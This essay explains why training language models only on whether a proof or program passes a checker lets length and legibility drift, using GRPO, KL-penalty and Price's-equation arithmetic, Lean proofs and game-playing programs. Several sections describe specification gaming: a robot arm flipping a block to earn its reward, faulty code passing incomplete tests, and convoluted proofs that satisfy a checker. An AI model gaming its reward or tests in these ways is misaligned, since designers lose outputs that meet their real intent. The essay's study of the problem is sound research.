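# Correct but Convoluted: What Happens to Brevity and Legibility When a Model Is Rewarded Only for Being Right

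## Training a model on whether its answer is right

Many of the AI systems that solve mathematics problems and write software learned part of that skill through what researchers usually call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, attempts a problem. Another program checks whether the answer, proof or code is right, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on correctness, so a model can earn full reward for work that is long or hard to follow.

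Even a small problem can have very different correct solutions. Take the claim that n² + n is even for every whole number n. A direct proof factors the expression as n(n + 1). One of two neighbouring whole numbers is always even, so their product is even. A roundabout proof checks last digits. A number is even exactly when its last digit is, and the last digit of n² + n depends only on the last digit of n, which leaves ten cases. If n ends in 3, for example, then 9 + 3 = 12, so n² + n ends in 2. The other nine cases also come out even. Both proofs are complete, so a grader who marks only for correctness gives them the same mark. But the factoring proof shows why the claim is true in two lines, while the digit proof takes ten calculations whose even results look like coincidences to the reader.

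### Sampling, checking, adjusting

Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so two attempts at the same problem can differ. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over possible outputs for each problem. Researchers use the term "policy" for the model being trained, viewed as this distribution.

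Training repeats the same steps for each problem. The policy writes several outputs, and a verifier (whatever judges the outputs) gives each one a numerical score, called the reward. An optimisation program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities. This makes tokens from outputs that scored above average slightly more likely in their contexts, and tokens from those that scored below average slightly less likely.

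The Chinese company DeepSeek used this cycle to train R1-Zero (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Each training step used 32 questions and 16 outputs per question, so the full run of 10,400 steps produced more than five million outputs. During training, the model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school math competition with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

A verdict reward depends only on whether the final output passes the check, and is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For a mathematics question with a definite answer, the model writes its answer inside a box. A program then extracts the answer and compares it with an answer key, as *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes. The reasoning trace, the text that the model writes while working towards its answer, plays no part in the comparison. For a programming task, the verifier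 runs the code against a set of tests. For a formal proof, the verifier is a proof checker. DeepSeek also added a reward for enclosing the reasoning between designated tags, but this reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

In symbols, let x be a problem, y an output, θ the model's parameters and R(x, y) the verdict, 0 or 1. Training tries to maximise

J(θ) = average of R(x, y) over problems and sampled outputs.

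The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so J(θ) is the probability that the verifier accepts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) point out in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the objective therefore doesn't distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones that pass the check. For the same reason, it doesn't distinguish between two correct outputs that differ only in length or clarity.

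### The appeal of a pass-or-fail check

The obvious attraction of this method is its low cost. Hiring people to grade five million solutions would be impractical, but a program can grade them by comparing answers or running tests. Developers also don't need to collect worked solutions for the model to imitate. DeepSeek deliberately skipped training on such solutions for R1-Zero because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model would find by itself.

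An exact check is also hard to fool. The usual alternative is a reward model, a second neural network that learns to predict how good an output is. Because its predictions can be wrong, the policy can drift towards outputs that score well without being good. DeepSeek observed this in large training runs and did not use reward models for its reasoning tasks, also citing the expense of retraining them. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes correctness rewards as reliable where exact checking is possible, and says the policy cannot directly manipulate them, but finds them too coarse for responses that meet only some requirements.

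More detailed rewards do not always help, either. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, trained a model to write formal proofs and tried a more structured reward based on the proof checker's detailed feedback. This produced no favourable results, and they kept the simple reward for success or failure.

Verifiers can be fooled, some more easily than others. A program can pass every available test and fail on an input the tests omit. Training then reinforces the faulty program along with the sound ones. This is a case of specification gaming, behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. Moya and colleagues prove that no one can detect the problem from the training record alone, because the record looks the same whether or not some accepted outputs are wrong. Detecting it requires outside information, such as an audit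 of some accepted outputs. An answer key has a similar weakness, since faulty reasoning can produce the right number. Proof checkers are much harder to fool, which is one reason formal mathematics is a good place to study how a correctness reward affects other qualities of a model's output.

### Four proofs and one score

To judge whether an output is above average, the older standard method trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which drops the second model and compares each output with the average of its group, a set of attempts at the same problem. The resulting score is the output's advantage, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains as a measure of how much better an action is than the average in the same situation.

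Suppose that the policy writes four proofs of one theorem and a proof checker passes two of them.

| Proof | Length | Verdict | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 lines | pass | 1 | +0.5 |
| B | 400 lines | pass | 1 | +0.5 |
| C | 90 lines | fail | 0 | −0.5 |
| D | 150 lines | fail | 0 | −0.5 |

The rewards add up to 2, so the group average is 0.5, and proofs A and B both get an advantage of +0.5. The full formula also divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread that here equals 0.5:

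advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

That turns +0.5 into +1 and −0.5 into −1, and A and B remain equal. The length column never enters the calculation. If B ran to 40,000 lines, its score would be the same. (How the score then feeds into GRPO's loss is another matter, and *OR Else* (2026) mentions a known bias there that can favour longer responses.)

The advantage depends heavily on how the rest of the group does. If only proof A had passed, the average would be 0.25 and A would be 0.75 above it, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all four had passed, every reward would equal the average and every advantage would be zero. *RePO* (2025) lists this among GRPO's limitations, because a group with identical rewards provides almost no training signal. Ji and colleagues, who used a close relative of GRPO, therefore trained only on groups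 in which some proofs passed and some failed. Once a policy proves a theorem every time, it learns nothing more from a verdict reward on that theorem, even if one of the proofs is far shorter or clearer than the rest.

The score also doesn't distinguish the useful parts of a proof from the rest. When the reward comes only at the end, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token of the output. If 360 of B's 400 lines were unnecessary, they would get the same credit as the 40 that proved the result. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant in which a trained model scores each reasoning step, but that variant needs the kind of learned judge that developers can avoid by using a verdict reward.

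### Lean, its kernel and Mathlib

Much of the clearest evidence on this subject comes from Lean, a programming language and proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. Here is a complete theorem with a three-line proof:

```lean
theorem slippery (Rain Wet Slip : Prop)
    (h : Rain) (a : Rain → Wet) (b : Wet → Slip) : Slip := by
  have w : Wet := a h
  have s : Slip := b w
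  exact s
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement. It introduces three propositions (it is raining, the street is wet, the street is slippery) and three assumptions, which are that it is raining (`h`), that rain makes the street wet (`a`), and that a wet street is slippery (`b`). The conclusion, after the last colon, is that the street is slippery. In the proof that follows, each `have` line contains an intermediate claim and its justification. For example, `w` is the claim that the street is wet, which follows from applying `a` to `h`. Imperial College London's *have*, a page of course notes, compares the command to writing "I now claim that" in an ordinary proof. The last line, `exact s`, completes the proof by supplying `s`, which matches the conclusion exactly.

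Commands such as `have` and `exact` are tactics, which are instructions for building a proof. They produce a proof term, a fully explicit object in Lean's underlying logic. A small program called the kernel then checks the term, which is all the kernel does, according to Lean's reference manual. Programmers can make tactics as elaborate as they like, because a faulty one can at worst produce a term that the kernel rejects.

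According to Lean's guide to validating proofs, the kernel can establish that a formal statement has a proof, but people still have to judge whether the statement is the one its author meant. The guide also treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends a stricter procedure for them, which compares the statement with a trusted copy and can run the proof through several independently written kernels.

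None of these checks concerns style. The body of the proof above could be shortened to a single line, `exact b (a h)`. It could also be padded with an unused line before the last, such as one stating "it is raining and the street is wet". The kernel accepts all three versions. Lean does warn about some kinds of waste, and a developer could include those warnings in the reward. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with GRPO in *Leanabell-Prover*, using groups of 32 candidate proofs per theorem, they noticed that Lean's feedback included warnings about unnecessary or redundant steps. They chose to ignore those warnings whenever the proof passed.

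A proof that satisfies Lean's kernel can still be unfit for Mathlib, the language's main community library of mathematics, where human users apply a higher standard. Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, reported that in August 2026 the library had 285,000 theorems, 135,000 definitions, 770 contributors and 60 reviewers, 28 of whom can accept new material. Checking a contribution's logic is the easy part, as *Maintaining a Library of Formal Mathematics* (2020) observed, but a person has to judge whether the contribution fits the rest of the library. *Growing Mathlib*, by Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025), explains that human review is mandatory and that programs called linters look for faults the kernel lets through, such as unused assumptions and tactics that do nothing.

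### Brevity and legibility

An output is brief if it has few tokens, lines or proof steps. The choice of count matters, because a one-word tactic can expand into a proof term with many steps. Legibility is how easily a given reader can follow and check an output.

Brevity and legibility often don't go together. With Mathlib loaded, the single word `tauto`, a tactic that searches for simple logical arguments, proves the theorem about the slippery street. It is shorter than any version above and shows none of the reasoning. Here that hardly matters, since the argument is obvious, but the same thing happens with harder theorems. One set of course notes, *Interactive Theorem Proving using Lean, Winter 2026/27*, remarks that automation can turn a 20-line proof into one line and that, when badly used, it obscures the proof. Lean's official textbook says that tactics in general can make a proof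 shorter and easier to write but harder to read, because the reader has to guess what each instruction did. Making a proof more legible can also make it longer. One of Mathlib's linters warns when a tactic splits a proof into several parts and the author has not marked off the lines that deal with each part. The marks add slightly to the proof's length but make its structure easy to see.

So the table of four proofs doesn't show whether A or B is easier to read. The 400-line proof may contain unnecessary steps, or it may spell out steps that the 40-line proof leaves to automation.

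It also leaves open who is reading. Legibility depends on the reader, who may be a specialist, a student, a programmer who has to change the code next year, or another model that has to check the work. A specialist in Lean may prefer `exact b (a h)`, while a beginner will probably want the two `have` lines, and a person who has never seen Lean can read neither. A child who can multiply but has never learned to factor could check all ten cases in the roundabout proof about n² + n, but would get nothing from n(n + 1).

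## Why brevity and legibility drift when nothing rewards them

Proofs A and B earned the same score even though B was ten times as long. A reward that ignores length favours neither short nor long outputs, so the equal scores don't explain why proofs would get longer. In an idealised version of training, the correct outputs keep their starting mix of long and short. Average length can still rise if long outputs are correct more often than short ones.

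### Staying close to the starting policy

Developers often combine the reward with a penalty for departing from the policy that training started from. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Fix one problem, and write π0(y) for the probability that the starting policy produces output y and π(y) for the probability under the trained policy. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π0(y)) over outputs drawn from the trained policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it becomes large when training favours outputs that the starting policy almost never wrote. With a positive number β as the weight of the penalty, training tries to maximise

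J(π) = Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π0(y)).

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence.

*Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the best possible policy for this objective with a standard technique from calculus. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation adds a term λ(Σ π(y) − 1), where λ is a number that enforces the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

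r(y) − β·(log(π(y)/π0(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Rearranged, log(π(y)/π0(y)) equals r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every output. Taking exponentials turns this into

π*(y) = π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β) ÷ Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In short, π*(y) ∝ π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β). The formula has the shape of Bayes' rule, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads it that way, with the starting policy as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. It holds for rewards based on human preferences as well as for verdicts, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out.

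A verdict reward makes the formula very simple. The factor exp(r(y)/β) equals 1 for every failing output and exp(1/β) for every passing one. Any two correct outputs therefore get the same factor, which cancels when one compares them:

π*(A)/π*(B) = π0(A)/π0(B).

If the starting policy wrote the 400-line proof B three times as often as the 40-line proof A, the ideal trained policy does too. Lowering β, which weakens the penalty, removes more of the failing outputs, but GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) observe in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that it does not make a rare correct solution more likely relative to a common one.

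### How the average rises

Suppose a policy writes long and short proofs equally often. The long proofs have 400 lines and pass 60% of the time, while the short ones have 40 lines and pass 20% of the time. (These figures are invented.) The simplest training step discards every failure and keeps the successes in their existing proportions.

| Style | Verdict | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
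| Long, 400 lines | pass | 30% | 75% |
| Long, 400 lines | fail | 20% | 0% |
| Short, 40 lines | pass | 10% | 25% |
| Short, 40 lines | fail | 40% | 0% |

The share of long outputs rises from 50% to 75%, and the mean length rises from 220 lines to 310. The penalised optimum approaches these same values as β approaches zero. Larger values of β give intermediate results. The optimal policy passes 64% of the time and averages 257 lines at β = 1, 83% and 285 lines at β = 0.5, and 99% and 308 lines at β = 0.2.

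In this example, the mean output length rose only because the failures, which averaged 160 lines, disappeared. The correct outputs averaged 310 lines both before and after training, with three long proofs for every short one. A plot of the mean length of all outputs would therefore rise steadily, while a plot of only the correct ones would stay flat. Comparing the two plots helps separate this selection effect from other causes, such as a policy that has started to pad its proofs.

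The direction of the drift depends only on which style succeeds more often. If the two success rates are swapped, the same procedure lowers the mean from 220 lines to 130. Either pattern is plausible. Writing out intermediate claims breaks an argument into steps that are easier to get right, which favours long proofs. But every extra line of Lean is another chance to make a mistake, and a model pursuing a wrong approach may write many lines before it fails.

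The comparison also has to be between attempts at the same problem. Across a whole training set, short outputs may be correct more often because easy problems need less writing. GRPO compares each output only with other attempts at the same problem, so this difference between problems does not directly affect length. Long proofs can be correct less often overall but more often than short ones on each problem.

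### A formula from evolutionary biology

A short calculation gives the change in mean length directly. Let L be the length of an output and r its reward, and let E stand for an average over the outputs before selection. If each output's share after selection is proportional to its reward, the new mean length is E[L·r]/E[r]. Subtracting the old mean E[L] leaves

change in mean length = (E[L·r] − E[L]·E[r]) ÷ E[r] = Cov(L, r) ÷ E[r].

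The covariance, Cov(L, r), is positive when longer outputs tend to receive higher rewards and negative when they tend to receive lower ones. In the example, E[L·r] is 0.3 × 400 + 0.1 × 40 = 124, and E[L]·E[r] is 220 × 0.4 = 88, so the covariance is 36. Dividing it by E[r] gives 36/0.4 = 90, which is the rise from 220 to 310.

Biologists know this relation as part of Price's equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. The trait can be anything measurable, so the formula also covers legibility if someone can put a number on it. For example, Lean's kernel ignores comments, so if commented and uncommented proofs pass equally often, the covariance is zero and selection doesn't change the share of proofs that contain explanatory comments. But if the policy's one-line calls to automation pass more often than its spelled-out arguments,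 selection makes proofs shorter and, for many readers, harder to follow.

Computer scientists saw the same effect decades ago in genetic programming, a method that evolves computer programs. It starts with a population of random programs, scores each one (often by how many test cases it gets right), and produces the next generation by recombining or altering the better ones. The programs tend to grow much larger without getting correspondingly better, which researchers call bloat. Langdon and Poli, in *Price's Theorem and the MAX Problem*, reported evidence that Price's theorem applies to such populations, and that covariances measured in the first few generations could be used to predict how a run would go. Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, later rewrote an existing equation for average program size to show its direct link to the theorem.

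One account of bloat closely matches the example of the two styles. The usual way to recombine programs is to swap a piece of one for a piece of another. On average, the swaps alone don't change program size, but they create many tiny programs, nearly all of them useless. Selection discards these, so the average size rises in every generation.

Langdon and Poli, in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, give a different explanation, based on counting. After a while, a search with a fixed scoring rule mostly finds programs that do only as well as the existing ones. Any given solution can be written in many more long ways than short ones, since useless code can go almost anywhere, so a search with no preference about length will find the long versions more often. Lean proofs also have a huge number of padded variants that the kernel would accept, but a language model doesn't search them evenly. It starts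 from a policy shaped by human writing, which makes most absurdly padded proofs very unlikely, and the KL penalty helps keep them unlikely. Genetic programming starts from random programs and has neither constraint.

Poli and McPhee also worked out how to stop the growth. A common remedy subtracts c × length from each program's score, and they set c = Cov(L, r)/Var(L), where Var(L) is the variance of length. In the example, the variance is 180² = 32,400, so c = 36/32,400 = 1/900 of a point per line. On average, a long proof then scores 0.6 − 400/900 and a short one scores 0.2 − 40/900. Both are about 0.156, so neither style has an advantage. The coefficient has to be recalculated as the population changes. With this method, Poli and McPhee tightly controlled average program size, even when they varied the target size during a run.

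### Choosing between styles

The penalised optimum assumes that a policy can raise the probability of exactly those outputs that pass. That is a strong assumption, since a model often can't tell in advance whether a proof it is about to write will work. At the opposite extreme, imagine a policy that controls only its style. It writes a long proof with probability p and a short one otherwise, and the success rates stay at 60% and 20%. The probability of passing is then

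0.6p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.4p,

which is highest at p = 1. Without a KL penalty, such a policy ends up always writing long proofs. It averages 400 lines and still fails 40% of the time, whereas the ideal policy averaged 310 lines and nearly always passed.

A penalty on changes of style weakens this effect but doesn't prevent it. Starting from an even split, the optimal odds of long against short are exp(0.4/β), where 0.4 is the gap between the success rates and β is the weight of the penalty. At β = 0.1 the odds are about 55 to 1, so 98% of proofs are long. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove more generally, in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, that the optimum concentrates almost entirely on the best strategy whenever the gap in reward is large enough relative to the weight of the penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that for individual outputs, too, a linear difference in reward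 becomes an exponential difference in probability.

Real policies fall between the two extremes. They can learn to avoid particular mistakes within a style as well as to change styles, and the success rates change as they learn. If practice raised the short proofs' pass rate to 60%, the pressure towards length would vanish, but any shift that had already happened would remain.

### Drift among equally good outputs

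*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) proves that once every output is correct, a correctness-only objective gives every mix of long and short proofs the same score. Which mix a training run reaches depends on the starting policy, the optimisation method and chance.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, analyse what GRPO does in this situation without a KL penalty. Correct outputs share the same advantage, but the common ones appear in more samples and so receive more updates. For two correct solutions y₁ and y₂, the expected change in log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) at each step is

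η·A·K·(π(y₁) − π(y₂)),

where η is the learning rate, A the advantage of a correct output and K the group size. The expression is positive if y₁ is ahead, so its lead grows, and a larger lead grows faster. A solution that becomes rare enough drops out of the samples altogether. With groups of 16, a solution that the policy writes 1% of the time appears in only about 15% of groups, and in the others it receives no reinforcement.

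Lochab and colleagues checked this in a small artificial setting with three correct outputs, where they could track every probability exactly. The output that began with the highest probability ended up with most of the total. When all three began equally probable, random sampling gave one of them a lead and training amplified it. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) reach a similar conclusion without sampling noise in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. In their equations, each outcome's update is its advantage multiplied by its current probability, so the more probable of two equally good outcomes increases its lead. They consider this collapse unavoidable when training maximises expected reward alone, and say that a KL penalty can counteract it but needs careful tuning. In both analyses, the effect weakens as accuracy nears 100%, because the advantage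 of a correct output shrinks towards zero.

These calculations treat each solution as a separate item, but a language model's parameters affect all its outputs at once. Huang and colleagues offer some evidence that a whole method of solution still behaves like a single item. They took a 7-billion-parameter model's correct answers to a set of competition problems and measured how much an update towards one answer would also raise the probability of another. The increase was much larger when both answers used the same method.

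One style can also displace another during training. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), solutions that reasoned in code became steadily rarer, and natural-language reasoning dominated by the end. Many readers would welcome that change, but the reward did not target it, and the same process could just as well have favoured code.

Methods that preserve variety don't necessarily keep outputs short. Lochab and colleagues add a term to GRPO that spreads probability more evenly over the sampled correct responses, which helps a model find at least one right answer given many attempts. But padded proofs vastly outnumber concise ones, so a policy that chose evenly among every correct proof of up to 1,000 lines would almost always write close to 1,000.

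Training runs can also miss the penalised optimum for practical reasons. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that the KL penalty as GRPO usually implements it produces biased updates and doesn't optimise the intended objective. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that DAPO, a popular refinement of GRPO, drops the penalty, and that researchers working on reasoning often moved it from the reward into the loss to avoid penalising long responses. The formula for π* is therefore best read as a baseline that gives the mix of correct outputs training would preserve if nothing else interfered.

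### Two theories of omitted goals

Researchers have also asked more generally what happens to qualities, such as length, that an objective leaves out. They use the term "proxy objective" for a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. A verdict reward is a proxy whenever its designer cares about more than correctness.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but all of them draw on a limited shared resource. The paper's first theorem is that if the machine's optimisation settles, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise a rewarded attribute.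 This would improve its score, so the optimisation could not yet have settled.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content online. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100, so the best arrangement sets each to 5, for a total of 20. If the system optimises only revenue and engagement, and diversity and well-being can fall to zero, it ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement, for a total of 14.1. In the version the paper plots, total value rises at first, then declines as the system takes more from the omitted attributes. A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted attribute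 must be able to fall very low.

If writing out more cases raises a proof's chance of passing, then brevity and correctness compete, and the theorem correctly predicts that training will sacrifice brevity. But the theorem's central step fails for the 360 unnecessary lines in proof B, because adding them frees no resource that could make the proof more correct. Padding may even reduce the pass rate, since it adds places for errors and uses up the output length that developers allow. And once every attempt passes, sacrificing more brevity can't improve the score.

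The other theory comes from economics. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The worker dislikes effort and risk, and pay rises with the measured results. If effort on one task makes effort on another harder, then higher pay for the measured task draws the worker away from the unmeasured one. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity. When the neglected task matters enough, a fixed wage can be better than any bonus, if the worker will do a reasonable amount of both tasks without one. But if effort on one task makes the other easier, paying for one can improve both.

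*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) develops the general parallel between designing AI systems and drafting contracts. In both cases, people have to translate what they want into terms they can implement. The details fit less well, because a policy doesn't get tired and extra tokens don't reduce its reward unless the developer penalizes them. The closest equivalent to a worker's dislike of effort is the KL penalty, which discourages any departure from the starting policy. The starting policy, including any tendency to write concisely, then resembles the habits of a worker on a fixed wage. A larger β corresponds to a weaker bonus and has a similar drawback. In the example, β = 1 held the average to 257 lines, but more than a third of the proofs failed.

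Holmström and Milgrom's distinction between competing and mutually supporting tasks carries over best. A policy may become more accurate and more long-winded by learning to enumerate cases, or more accurate and more concise by learning to spot the factoring n(n + 1). The sign of the covariance shows which is happening, and it has to be measured in each case because neither theory can predict it.

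Improving a verdict reward can make matters worse overall. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. The paper finds that leaving out terms or ignoring fine distinctions between similar outcomes usually doesn't produce such a proxy. The policy that chooses only between styles shows why. Moving from an even split to long proofs alone raises the pass rate by 0.2 and adds 180 lines. If each added line reduces the benefit to the reader by more than 1/900 of the value of a correct proof, the reader is worse off even though the reward has gone up. Poli and McPhee's formula gave the same threshold for the length penalty.

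Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two general remedies. One is to prevent the machine from changing the attributes that its objective omits, and the KL penalty is a loose attempt at this. The other is to let people revise the objective as they see the results. Adding brevity to a reward is one such revision, but it can expose another omission. For example, a shortened proof may take the checker much longer to run.

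### A true verdict and an incomplete objective

All this looks a lot like specification gaming, which is behavior that meets the letter of an objective but not the designer's intention. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward.

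In that case, a high score was supposed to mean that the red block was on the blue one, and it wasn't. By contrast, when Lean's kernel accepts a 400-line proof of the intended theorem, the theorem does follow, but the objective has no term for the reader's time. An audit of accepted outputs would find no errors. More tests or a stricter checker wouldn't help either, since even a perfect verifier would accept both the long proof and a shorter one. Fixing this requires either adding a term to the objective or rewriting the proof afterwards.

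The line between the two is not sharp. Krakovna and colleagues note how easy it is to leave out a criterion when specifying an outcome, which lets a degenerate solution qualify. An unreadable proof could be described the same way. They also place surprising solutions on a spectrum from the flipped block to Move 37, which AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol and which astonished human experts but proved pivotal. They say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds apart.

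Whether a convoluted proof counts as specification gaming depends on what the designer intended. Suppose a company wants to know whether a piece of cryptographic software has a certain property, and will file the proof away once the kernel accepts it. A convoluted proof gives the company everything it wanted. If the proof was meant for Mathlib, it fails, because reviewers would reject it. When a designer wanted readable proofs but rewarded only correct ones, a convoluted proof strictly meets the definition of specification gaming. Designers often haven't decided which they want until they see what the model produces, so the classification can remain unsettled even when everyone agrees on the facts.

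Goodhart's law is usually paraphrased as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It barely applies to Lean's kernel as a test of whether a theorem has been proved, because even millions of attempts to pass the test don't make it less reliable, barring bugs in the kernel. The law does apply if people treat passing as a sign of general quality. When people write proofs by hand, the proofs that pass tend to be readable too, because a careful author usually attends to both correctness and readability. Training a model only on whether its proofs pass produces correct proofs without that care. This resembles the mechanism that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant called causal when they distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in 2018. Two qualities share a common cause, so raising one directly doesn't improve the other.

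### Programs that only needed to win

A language model may write a rambling proof because nothing rewarded brevity, but it may also be imitating rambling human writing in its training data. Game-playing programs offer a cleaner test, since several of the strongest learned without any human text or human games.

AlphaGo is only a partial example, since it studied human games before it played against itself. (Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules alone.) A win by half a point in Go counts as much as a win by fifty, and DeepMind trained AlphaGo to maximise its chance of winning, whatever the margin. When it was comfortably ahead, it often chose safe moves that gave away points, and some of these looked like mistakes to human players. Giving up points usually had a benefit, because a simpler position with a smaller lead can leave the opponent fewer ways to recover. The omitted goal,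 a larger margin, was therefore competing with the rewarded one, much as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that learned by playing against itself, would often put off checkmate in positions it was certain to win, playing moves that gained nothing and made no visible progress. A program that estimates only the result of the game has little basis for choosing between a mate in five moves and a mate in fifty if it expects to win either way. Every winning line had the same value, so incidental features of the network and the search determined which one it played. The rules of chess limit the delay, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

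In both games, developers dealt with the problem by rewarding what the original objective had left out. KataGo, a Go program that David Wu released in 2019, also learned from self-play, but its objective combines a main reward for winning with a smaller, bounded one for the score. This discourages it from giving up points once the result is clear. Leela's developers trained the network to predict how many moves remained in the game, and the search can use that prediction to prefer the quicker of two equally certain wins. A program that gave too much weight to points would risk a won game to get more of them.

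The earlier programs won by the rules, which was enough for a designer who wanted only victories but might not have been for someone who wanted to study their play. For chess endings with only a few pieces, complete tables list the fastest possible mate, so anyone can count exactly how many moves a program wasted. Most proofs can't be measured this way, because no one knows the length of the shortest one. Even in chess, the fastest mate is sometimes a sequence that baffles grandmasters, while a slower, textbook method would be easy to follow.

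## Long machine proofs of competition problems, and a model trained to shorten them

The shortest proof of most theorems is unknown, but finding a shorter proof shows that the earlier one was longer than necessary. Researchers have used this to study provers, AI systems that write formal proofs. An extreme case is the solution by ByteDance's Seed-Prover to Problem 1 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students.

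For a whole number n ≥ 3, the points (a, b) with a and b positive whole numbers and a + b ≤ n + 1 form a triangle. Together, n different lines must cover all of these points. A line is sunny if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle, and the problem is to find how many of the n lines can be sunny. The answer is 0, 1 or 3.

Most of the proof takes a few sentences. The border of the triangle contains 3(n − 1) points, and a line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two of them. If n is greater than 3, n such lines can't cover the border, so at least one line must run along a side. That line isn't sunny, and removing it leaves the same problem for n − 1. Repeating this step reduces the problem to n = 3, which a person can check by hand.

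Seed-Prover's proof in Lean has 4,357 lines. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that it is 16 times as long, in characters, as its informal counterpart. Some of that difference is normal, because Lean needs a justification for steps that a person accepts at sight, such as the number of points on the border. Around 2000, Freek Wiedijk measured the same ratio for several formalised texts and found values near 4 after compressing both versions. His figures are only a rough guide because they come from older proof checkers and textbook material, but 16 is well above them.

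### What the training rewarded

Gu and colleagues blame convoluted proofs on the provers' training, which rewards only correctness. They write that the proofs are full of redundant steps or depend on powerful automation where a simple step would do. Their experiments show that much shorter proofs exist and that a fairly small model can find many of them. They did not test their claim about the cause, which would require comparing two provers that differed only in whether length affected their reward.

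The rewards also depended on slightly more than correctness. Seed-Prover received 1 for a proof and 0 for a failure, but Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seed-Prover*, added a penalty to make it state lemmas, or intermediate results, before the main theorem. Most of the other proofs that Gu and colleagues shortened came from Goedel-Prover-V2, an open model from a team led by Princeton researchers. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) report in *Goedel-Prover-V2* that they penalised overlong outputs during training and left out a normalisation step in GRPO that can favour long responses. But an overlong penalty mainly discourages extremely long outputs. In tests the model could write up to 30,000 tokens, including its reasoning, so a proof could be several times longer than necessary without coming near that limit.

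Other factors could explain why both systems wrote long proofs. Goedel-Prover-V2 was first trained on proofs by an earlier model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and may have picked up that model's style. Its reinforcement learning then ran without a KL penalty, so nothing in the objective kept its style from changing.

Seed-Prover's search itself favored lemmas with long proofs. For the hardest problems, the system starts with about 5,000 conjectures and tries to prove or disprove each one. Over several days it accumulates thousands of proved facts. It removes those that look irrelevant or have short proofs, ranks the rest, and gives the model a few hundred to use in the final proof. This filtering is still a sensible way to find hard, useful lemmas. Problem 1 needed this kind of search, and the system finished it only after the competition's deadline.

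Machine-written proofs can be short. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) notes that more than a third of the proofs by the first language-model prover for Lean, which learned by imitating human proofs, were shorter than Mathlib's. The comparison covers only theorems the prover proved, which were probably among the easier ones, but it fits the idea that the long style came from the later systems' training or search.

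### How ProofOptimizer works

ProofOptimizer takes a Lean proof that already passes and looks for a shorter proof of the same theorem. It measures length in Lean tokens. A name counts as one token however long it is, and comments, line breaks and the theorem's statement aren't counted.

The first step is a linter that deletes tactics with no effect on the state of the proof. Gu and colleagues tested it on Goedel-Prover-V2's solutions to two sets of problems: miniF2F, which collects high-school competition problems, and PutnamBench, which draws on the Putnam, a harder competition for undergraduates. The linter shortened the miniF2F proofs by 9% on average and the PutnamBench proofs by 7%. Tactics that do nothing at all were therefore a small part of the excess. (ByteDance's own Lean software could already remove useless tactics and assumptions.)

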